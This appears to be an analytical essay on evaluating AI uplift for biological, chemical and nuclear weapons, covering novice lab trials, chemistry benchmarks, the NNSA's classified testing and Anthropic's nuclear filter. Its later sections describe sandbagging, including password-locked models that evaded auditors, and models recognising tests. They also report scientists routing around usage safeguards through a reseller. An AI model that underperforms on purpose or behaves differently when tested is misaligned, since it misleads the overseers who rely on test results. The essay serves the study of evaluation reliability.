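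Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the controls.

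Models didn't help on one task, designing part of a virology experiment, where the control group scored 58 per cent and the model group 53 per cent. Both groups had received the paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the help models usually give comes from finding the right paper, so providing it removed the advantage. If so, models would be less useful to people who already know the literature. But participants also received incomplete instructions by accident, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

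Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hindered participants little, because 89.6 per cent of those with models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also argue that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but a study done at a computer cannot show this.

### Novices in a laboratory

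The non-profit Active Site tested laboratory work directly in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. They worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

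Together, the five tasks used a harmless virus to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could not ask the staff for technical help.

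An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, but the staff who scored them saw only coded samples, with both groups mixed. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

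The main outcome was whether participants succeeded at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) managed all three, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the model group would have put it slightly ahead.

The model group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding dropouts weakens the random assignment, because having a model may affect who stays.

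Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another, and a group that gets more people started will usually stay ahead for several steps. It still suggests that models helped people begin unfamiliar work.

The trial's most quoted estimate combines the results of all five tasks. The researchers used a statistical model that treats the tasks as related, so that results from the easier ones inform the estimates for those at which few people succeeded. It predicts that access to language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and gives an 86 per cent probability that they help at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people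 had succeeded, and the estimate depends on how similar the tasks are. It is a reasonable best guess, but weaker evidence than a planned comparison would have been.

### Why both results can be true

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Written questions and computing tasks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Main result, internet only | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
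| Main result, with models | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Estimated uplift | Odds ratio of 4.16 overall | Ratio of 1.4 for a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Participants in both studies used much the same models, and the laboratory group's models had no safety classifiers switched on, so neither better models nor safeguards can explain the gap.

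Written tests and laboratory work probably differ most in what a person has to do with the model's answer. On a written test, a participant can gain a lot just by passing the answer on. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination, judge by eye whether they are healthy and handle tiny amounts of liquid. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

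Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because one wrong ingredient can waste days. When the participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied cold war weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

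Hong and colleagues also consider whether the participants used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough, though better-trained users might still get more out of the same models.

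The studies also scored participants differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas participants in the laboratory had to complete three tasks to count as a success. A gain on the first task doesn't show up in that result if nearly everybody fails the second. The per-task estimate avoids this problem and suggests that models do help in the laboratory, though probably less than they do at a computer.

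### How large an effect could the laboratory trial have missed?

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers usually want a power of at least 80 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level, which means that a trial of a useless model would raise a false alarm only once in twenty times. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

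n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where 7.84 follows from the choice of 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent level.

Suppose models really double the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The part in square brackets is then 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868, or 0.176. Multiplying this by 7.84 and dividing by 0.066² gives about 317 people in each group, whereas the trial had about 77.

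The same formula gives the numbers for other effects:

| True success rate with models | Increase over 6.6% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | About 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | About 317 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | About 99 |
| 26.4% | 4 times | About 51 |

The trial was therefore big enough to detect a quadrupling, but would probably have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and needs fewer people than a two-sided test, but detecting a doubling would still have taken about 250 people in each group. They calculated that the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 12 per cent with models.

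The trial was weaker than the researchers had planned. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. But assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the results provided little information for comparing the groups.

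Now that the results are known, the confidence interval is more informative than the power. The interval for the ratio of 0.79 is 0.24 to 2.62. (The per-task estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The data are thus compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The difference was not significant, but this doesn't show that models don't help. Even at the top of the interval, about five in six novices with models would have failed.

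The result still surprised a group of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), who had expected success rates of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with models. A co-author writing for METR (2026) reports that several of them then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems justified, mainly because both groups in the trial did badly. The trial is much better evidence that this work is hard for novices than that models make no difference to them.

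Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the uplift. Their estimate is a judgement, as is any estimate of the probability of an attack based on a laboratory exercise.

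A real attempt could also be harder or easier than the trial. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. They could practise the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Real attackers would lack these advantages, but they could take longer than eight weeks, work together and pay for help. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. Nine novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of those nine also had no model.

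### Are there newer trials?

The laboratory trial tested mid-2025 models, and current models are much stronger. Active Site has planned a follow-up and expected to publish it later in 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, says newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. These errors held back many participants in 2025, so making fewer of them could help novices more than a few more points on a written test would.

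New trials are slow to appear for practical reasons. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. This would work only if companies can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do with an open-weight model.

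Researchers could increase a trial's statistical power without recruiting more people by choosing a main outcome that counts partial progress, such as how far participants get in eight weeks. But progress through the early steps may matter little for someone who can never complete the last one.

Future trials could also use a different comparison group. To measure marginal risk, the developer of a new open-weight model might compare it with one that people can already download, rather than with the internet.

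It is sensible to ask this before releasing an open-weight model, but the answer can't show how much either model helps. Suppose that 5 per cent of people would succeed with the internet alone and 20 per cent with either model. The new model's marginal uplift would be zero, although each model had quadrupled the success rate. A small trial can also easily miss a real difference between two models, so finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that the new model adds little. The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

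Refusals would complicate the comparison further. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm. If a trial's participants used a version that refuses, their results would be weak evidence about a copy retrained to comply.

### What about trained scientists?

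Novices are the easiest people to recruit and the most numerous, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The results of OpenAI's 2024 trial were consistent with this. Biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

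Anthropic has since run trials with biologists who have doctorates. Participants who used its Opus and Mythos models worked much faster than those who had only the internet and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, but every protocol contained a critical error. The models were also too agreeable, often encouraging and developing experts' unworkable ideas. These trials were written exercises, and apparently nobody has published a trial of experts doing the laboratory work.

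Such a trial would be harder to design than one with novices. METR points out that it is hard to recruit teams of experts and to define success when the work is new. Participants also can't work on an actual biological weapon, because making parts of one to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

The best public information about how experts use models outside trials comes from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which describes five biological cases as well as the weapons cases. All the people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim they intended any harm.

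In the first case, Claude's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application made the research look civilian, but the work was planned for a military institute. Anthropic linked the requests to a reseller platform that gave model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, which suggests that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

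Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to two of its weakest models, which helped plan studies, analyse data and write up the research. Anthropic considers the uplift limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistics. The research was about weakening a virus, so the filters let it through. But knowing which genes protect a virus from the immune system is also useful to somebody who wants to strengthen one.

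The last two cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components and software for improving them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters didn't hinder most of this work, because they were designed mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

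It is hard to infer intent from these cases. Some of the research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and Anthropic says that scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know what their work is for. People in unsupported countries have to conceal their location to use Claude, so concealment is weak evidence that they were hiding a weapon. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, though a researcher might also want vague reports to protect a patent or follow ordinary secrecy rules. Anthropic looked through 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

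Whatever these scientists intended, they were very different from the participants in the novice trials. They had training and colleagues, and several apparently had laboratories and samples, so they didn't need a model to teach them how to grow cells. Claude mostly saved them time on reading, planning, analysis and writing. A trial that counts how many people complete a basic procedure would record little or no uplift for them, since nearly all of them could do it already. To detect uplift, a trial would have to measure how much faster or better they do research they find difficult.

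Like the weapons cases, these have no comparison group, so they can't provide that measurement. A scientist who got a grant application from Opus 5 in an hour could presumably have written one without it, perhaps in a few weeks. Saving that time might bring the experiments forward if the research was waiting for money, but it would make little difference if the animal studies were holding it up.

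## How is help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons tested?

Far fewer tests have been published on help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than on help with biological weapons. In chemistry, outside experts can write difficult questions and publish the models' scores. But the facts needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons design are secret, so the most informative tests take place inside government, which does not release the results.

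### A chemistry test with ambiguous questions

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government body that began as the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

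*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the benchmark's 600 questions, which chemistry experts wrote and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. They cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. All are dual-use, meaning the same answer could serve legitimate research or help someone do harm, and they read like questions chemists ask. Scale keeps them private so they stay out of models' training data.

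The 30 or so models averaged about 50 per cent on capability, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 per cent without a model and about 48 per cent with one. This was a substantial gain, but people with a model did no better than the average model by itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that novices in biology often scored lower than the models they were using.

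FedScoop describes uplift in this study as help beyond a person's existing knowledge. If the participants without a model could not search the web, a search engine might have given them part of the same gain. The participants were also not typical novices, since a chemistry graduate can recognise a bad answer more easily than someone with no training.

DualChem also found that models often identified a question as dual-use but, in most cases, gave a substantive answer anyway. Recognising a risk was only weakly connected to refusing to answer. The models also rated the severity of scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' labels.

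Answering a flagged question can be reasonable. Most people who ask how to purify a compound presumably have a good reason, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. The weak connection between risk and refusal is more worrying. If one model refuses the most dangerous tenth of the questions and another refuses a random tenth, they have the same refusal rate, but only the first provides much protection. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and that they did not.

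Further training could improve a model's judgement and leave its accuracy on chemistry questions unchanged.

Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any domain the government cares about. The questions are also private, so outsiders can't easily check how difficult they are or whether the grading is fair.

### What a multiple-choice test adds

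Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Beam scored 62.4 per cent, and the open-weight models in the comparison ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent. Guessing accounts for part of these scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

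This gives a k of about 50 per cent for Beam and 71 per cent for GLM-5.3, the highest scorer. The correction is only rough because real models often have partial knowledge.

Reflection calculated the probability each model assigned to the letters A to D and counted the most probable letter as its answer, rather than having the model write one. A model can't refuse in this format, so refusals don't lower its score as they can on a written test. But it also can't reason before choosing, which probably puts models trained to work through problems at a disadvantage.

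Reflection cautions that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. The test doesn't show whether a model can combine facts in a multi-step task, or whether it would help a user who asked. DualChem comes closer to practical assistance because its questions resemble a chemist's requests, and because Scale measured how well people performed when using a model. But both tests assess only answers and don't require anyone to carry out the chemistry.

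Reflection concludes, partly based on its test, that Beam adds no material chemical risk beyond comparable open-weight models. The scores support this reasonably well, since Beam was almost 16 points behind GLM-5.3 and the standard error of a score on 408 questions is about 2.4 points. Reflection also says that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of publicly available science, which the scores can't establish. WMDP leaves out information considered too sensitive to publish, so knowing some of it would not raise a model's score.

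Chemistry also got much less attention than biology in Reflection's assessment. The company reports seven automated biology tests and a small human trial, but only one test of chemical knowledge, supplemented by an outside evaluation. Nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the four categories of severe risk it assesses.

### Testing chemical skills instead of lists of chemicals

In *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a researcher with a recent doctorate in chemistry argues that people too often assume biological tests cover chemistry. The researcher doubts that asking a model about 500 dangerous chemicals would be enough. Knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from planning its synthesis, finding precursors (the ingredients for making it), working out why a reaction failed or producing it in larger amounts.

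Quantity matters more in chemistry than in biology because chemicals don't multiply after release. A small amount of a contagious virus can start an epidemic, whereas the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone makes and releases. Someone who can make a few milligrams in a laboratory may be unable to make kilograms, and people who design biology tests have little reason to examine how production is scaled up.

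The author also wants tests to include more than text. Chemists learn what they have made from spectra and other instrument readings, and they may notice that a mixture looks wrong without being able to say why. Written questions don't test whether a model can interpret such evidence. Testers could check this safely by giving a model the records of a failed batch of a harmless compound and asking what went wrong.

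A commenter objected that biology deserves priority because a pandemic could do far more harm than any chemical attack. The author accepted the difference in scale but replied that treating chemistry as part of biology still hides skills specific to chemistry. Both points seem right. The danger of a pandemic is a good reason to spend more on biological tests, but not to use them in place of chemical tests, as OpenAI does.

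A very large benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 samples on chemical properties, legal use and synthesis, some in adversarial settings. The review calls the benchmark's findings provisional because it had not passed peer review. The range of topics also makes an overall score hard to interpret. If a model wrongly calls a pesticide harmless, a user could be injured, but that mistake is little evidence that the model would help someone make a weapon.

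### Why a company can't grade the decisive nuclear questions

Public sources cover a great deal of nuclear physics, and a company can easily test whether a model knows it. It is harder to test the engineering details needed to get from a textbook explanation to a working weapon. Whoever writes the questions needs to know which problems delay a real weapons programme, and people who know this from classified work can't use it in a company's test. Even without an answer, a question could reveal which problem matters.

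Grading is just as difficult. If a model gives a detailed answer that differs from everything in the public literature, it may have made the details up or worked out something correct that governments keep secret. A grader without a security clearance can't tell which, and so can't recognise the most dangerous answers. Hiring more physicists would help only if they had access to the secret information, and then they could not freely explain their marks to the company.

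### What the US government tests

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. NNSA experts examined whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. The work took place in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 2024 US government memorandum also called for classified testing of AI models.

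Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later told WIRED that the NNSA had since tested successive Claude models and given the company feedback, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic therefore learned what kinds of conversation worry the government, but not necessarily the secret facts that explain why.

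The public has learned much less. In 2024, Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings from the tests. The company's later account gives accuracy figures for the filter but none for Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The filter's existence doesn't show what the tests found, because Anthropic might have built it after alarming answers or as a precaution.

### What the filter's accuracy means

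Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96 per cent accurate in testing. The figure comes from testing a safeguard, so it doesn't measure what Claude could contribute to a weapon.

Anthropic tested the filter on artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly. Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA did not have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations. The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct.

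These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning. All the errors were missed prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the concerning ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were benign. A filter that raises no false alarms on 80 benign prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent.

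Even a low false-alarm rate matters in real use, because very few people who mention nuclear weapons are trying to build one. If one in 1,000 nuclear conversations were concerning and the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught.

After Anthropic started using the filter, events in the Middle East led many users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of these harmless conversations. A further step, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but company testers may write more obvious prompts than someone trying to avoid attention.

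Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the filter security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter has nothing to protect if that data never contained nuclear secrets.

Khlaaf's objection is strong against the idea that Claude might recite a classified design, but weaker against other kinds of help. A model could collect scattered public facts, do engineering calculations or find a mistake in a user's work. Only people with access to the secrets can tell whether such help gets close to them. The objection is therefore a better argument for publishing some outcome of the classified tests than for abandoning them.

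### Does the testing continue?

The NNSA's work with Anthropic became uncertain in 2026. On 27 February, after a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Agencies had six months to phase the products out. A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, as Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

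These statements don't show whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge is different from using it for office work. The vulnerability-finding exercise with US intelligence agencies, reported in June, also suggests that the order did not end all cooperation. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* lists the filter among past projects with the Energy Department, but the tests may have continued after the filter was finished.

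The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on classified tests. A company that loses access to the government's experts can't replace them with a commercial laboratory. A government can examine an open-weight model more easily, because it can download the model and test it in a secure facility without the developer's help. But by then other people can download it too, so a bad result would come too late to keep the model private.

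### The Asilomar meeting

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons at Asilomar in California. They came from universities, national laboratories, governments, AI companies and elsewhere. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but it takes weapons experts to judge when it creates a concrete risk. They want a standing forum where companies and weapons experts decide together which capabilities need closer examination or limits.

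The organisers also published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). One is that developers should assess emerging capabilities before release and consider whether they lower practical barriers to obtaining or using weapons. Another, on AI for monitoring and verification, includes a warning against disclosing sensitive information that could help malicious actors.

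For nuclear weapons, these two aims conflict because a developer can't fully assess its model without information that governments have good reason to withhold. The proposed forum might help if some members had security clearances and could give companies usable conclusions without revealing the underlying facts, as the NNSA did with its list of indicators. The principles don't specify a test or a passing score. The conference secretariat adopted them based on the discussions, so they don't necessarily represent the views of everyone who attended.

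Another principle is to protect nuclear and biological facilities against AI-enhanced attacks, including attacks meant to enable the theft of material. For nuclear weapons, such attacks may matter more than the design information a model can provide.

### How materials limit what a knowledge test can show

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making it takes large, expensive facilities, and governments guard existing stocks, so explanations alone are not enough to build a weapon. The barriers to chemical weapons are less absolute. Governments restrict some precursors, but many chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. A builder still needs the skill to handle dangerous substances and make enough of the product.

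A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let m be the probability of getting the materials and s the probability of building a working weapon once somebody has them. Then

probability of success = m × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group in 10,000 could get fissile material and that a model raises s from 10 to 50 per cent. Out of 100,000 groups that try, the number that succeed rises from one to five. Now suppose that one group in five could get the materials for a chemical weapon and that a model raises s from 1 to 5 per cent. The number that succeed rises from 200 to 1,000. The model multiplies success by five in both cases, but it adds four successes in the first and 800 in the second. (A single nuclear success could still kill far more people.)

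This calculation assumes that the model helps only with s. If it also helped someone steal material, evade export controls or run an enrichment plant, m would rise too, and a test of design knowledge would not measure this. A nuclear assessment should therefore include tests of access to materials, such as attacks on a simulated facility's network or purchases from mock suppliers.

A government that already has fissile material has passed the hardest barrier, so help with design could save it time. But it probably also has trained scientists, and the basic science is about 80 years old.

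In chemistry, written questions about troubleshooting come closer to the actual constraints, though a correct answer doesn't provide handling skill or safe equipment. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for skilled handling. The 2025 review on organic synthesis recommends that a model in such a laboratory propose actions without unrestricted authority to carry them out. Separate controls would limit the available chemicals and actions, require approval in stages and provide an independent emergency stop. A test of the whole laboratory would have to check these controls as well as the model's chemistry.

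Radiological weapons need neither fissile material nor a secret warhead design. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the main constraints are how securely those sources are kept and how dangerous they are to handle. Secrecy also hinders testing much less than it does for nuclear weapons, so a company could test more of the relevant knowledge with radiation safety specialists, with or without security clearances. It could test access to the sources with the same mock suppliers it would use for controlled chemicals.

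## When does a test result mislead?

A model can score low on a weapons test despite having a dangerous ability, or score high without posing the danger the score suggests. Missing a dangerous ability is probably the worse mistake, because developers use low scores to justify leaving protections off. Shah and colleagues describe this as an argument from inability, which holds that nobody can misuse a model for something it can't do. The argument is weak if the testers didn't try hard to find the ability.

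### Did the testers get the model's best work?

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Weak elicitation, such as using one plain prompt and no tools, is the most common reason a score is too low.

The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

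chance of a success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. One tester could report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same model, and both would be right. Which number is more useful depends on how easily the user can recognise a success. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so ten quick attempts are nearly as good as one reliable attempt. A novice with ten laboratory plans, one of which would work, might need weeks to try each one.

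A failure is also hard to interpret when the model has had few attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network, but a model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

Even small changes to a test's software can change its scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company updated its copy of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 59 per cent on the old version and 55 per cent on the new one, while Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59 per cent and moved ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. That seems right, which means a gap of three or four points between two companies' reports isn't meaningful either.

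Testers have less time than a determined attacker, but this can be offset by giving them other advantages. When Google DeepMind tests safeguards, for example, the attacking team may know exactly how the protections work. In a capability test, the equivalent would be good tools, many attempts, expert help and further training. Even then, testers can't prove that no better method exists, so a low score means only that they didn't find the ability with the effort they made.

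### Refusals that look like ignorance

Suppose a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its score is 36 per cent if the tester marks refusals as wrong and 60 per cent if the tester leaves them out. The share it could have answered correctly could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to 76 per cent, if it knew them all. Readers can't interpret either score alone unless the report also gives the refusal rate.

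Refusals can make a model score below its actual ability. Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert probing, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons, because refusals had lowered the scores on all of these.

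Testing a helpful-only version of the model has limits too. That version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. It was also an earlier version of the model than the one released. The training that removes refusals may also change other behavior. Experts found the model presented optimistic plans and gave way when challenged, and Anthropic suspects this fault is worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the test results may understate how useful the released model would be to somebody who got past its safeguards.

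### Models that fail on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do it on its own, but developers could also cause it. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities, and an honest one could try to remove dangerous knowledge but only train the model not to reveal it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to see whether testers would notice models underperforming on purpose. One team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers verify that the models still had the ability. The other three did not underperform on purpose, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

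The testing team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. It then had another 80 hours, when it could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Coin flips would have classified two and a half correctly on average.

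Training was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some of the honest models also improved, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A tester who wants to know what a model can do can report the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now.

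Training a sandbagging model on a correct example to restore its performance would be harder in weapons tests. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, the example had to come from the same test, since training on other tasks didn't work. For some weapons tasks, a correct example would be hazardous or, as with warhead design, classified. Outside testers also need the developer's permission to train a closed model. Taylor and colleagues add that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own aims. They studied only tests with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model.

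Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5.1, 500 on biology and 300 on hacking. A second model rated each transcript for signs of deliberate underperformance, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This is mildly reassuring, because this check would probably catch a model that openly reasoned about failing. However, reading transcripts is also one of the methods that failed in the contest.

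### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use can hold back only on the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and today's models are fairly good at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which.

Researchers scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect record would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models do unprompted, because the researchers asked directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model that can spot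 a test when asked may not think about it while working.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that their internal activity partly distinguished tests from ordinary use. Traces of this were already present in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so developers may not be able to avoid it just by changing the assistant training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

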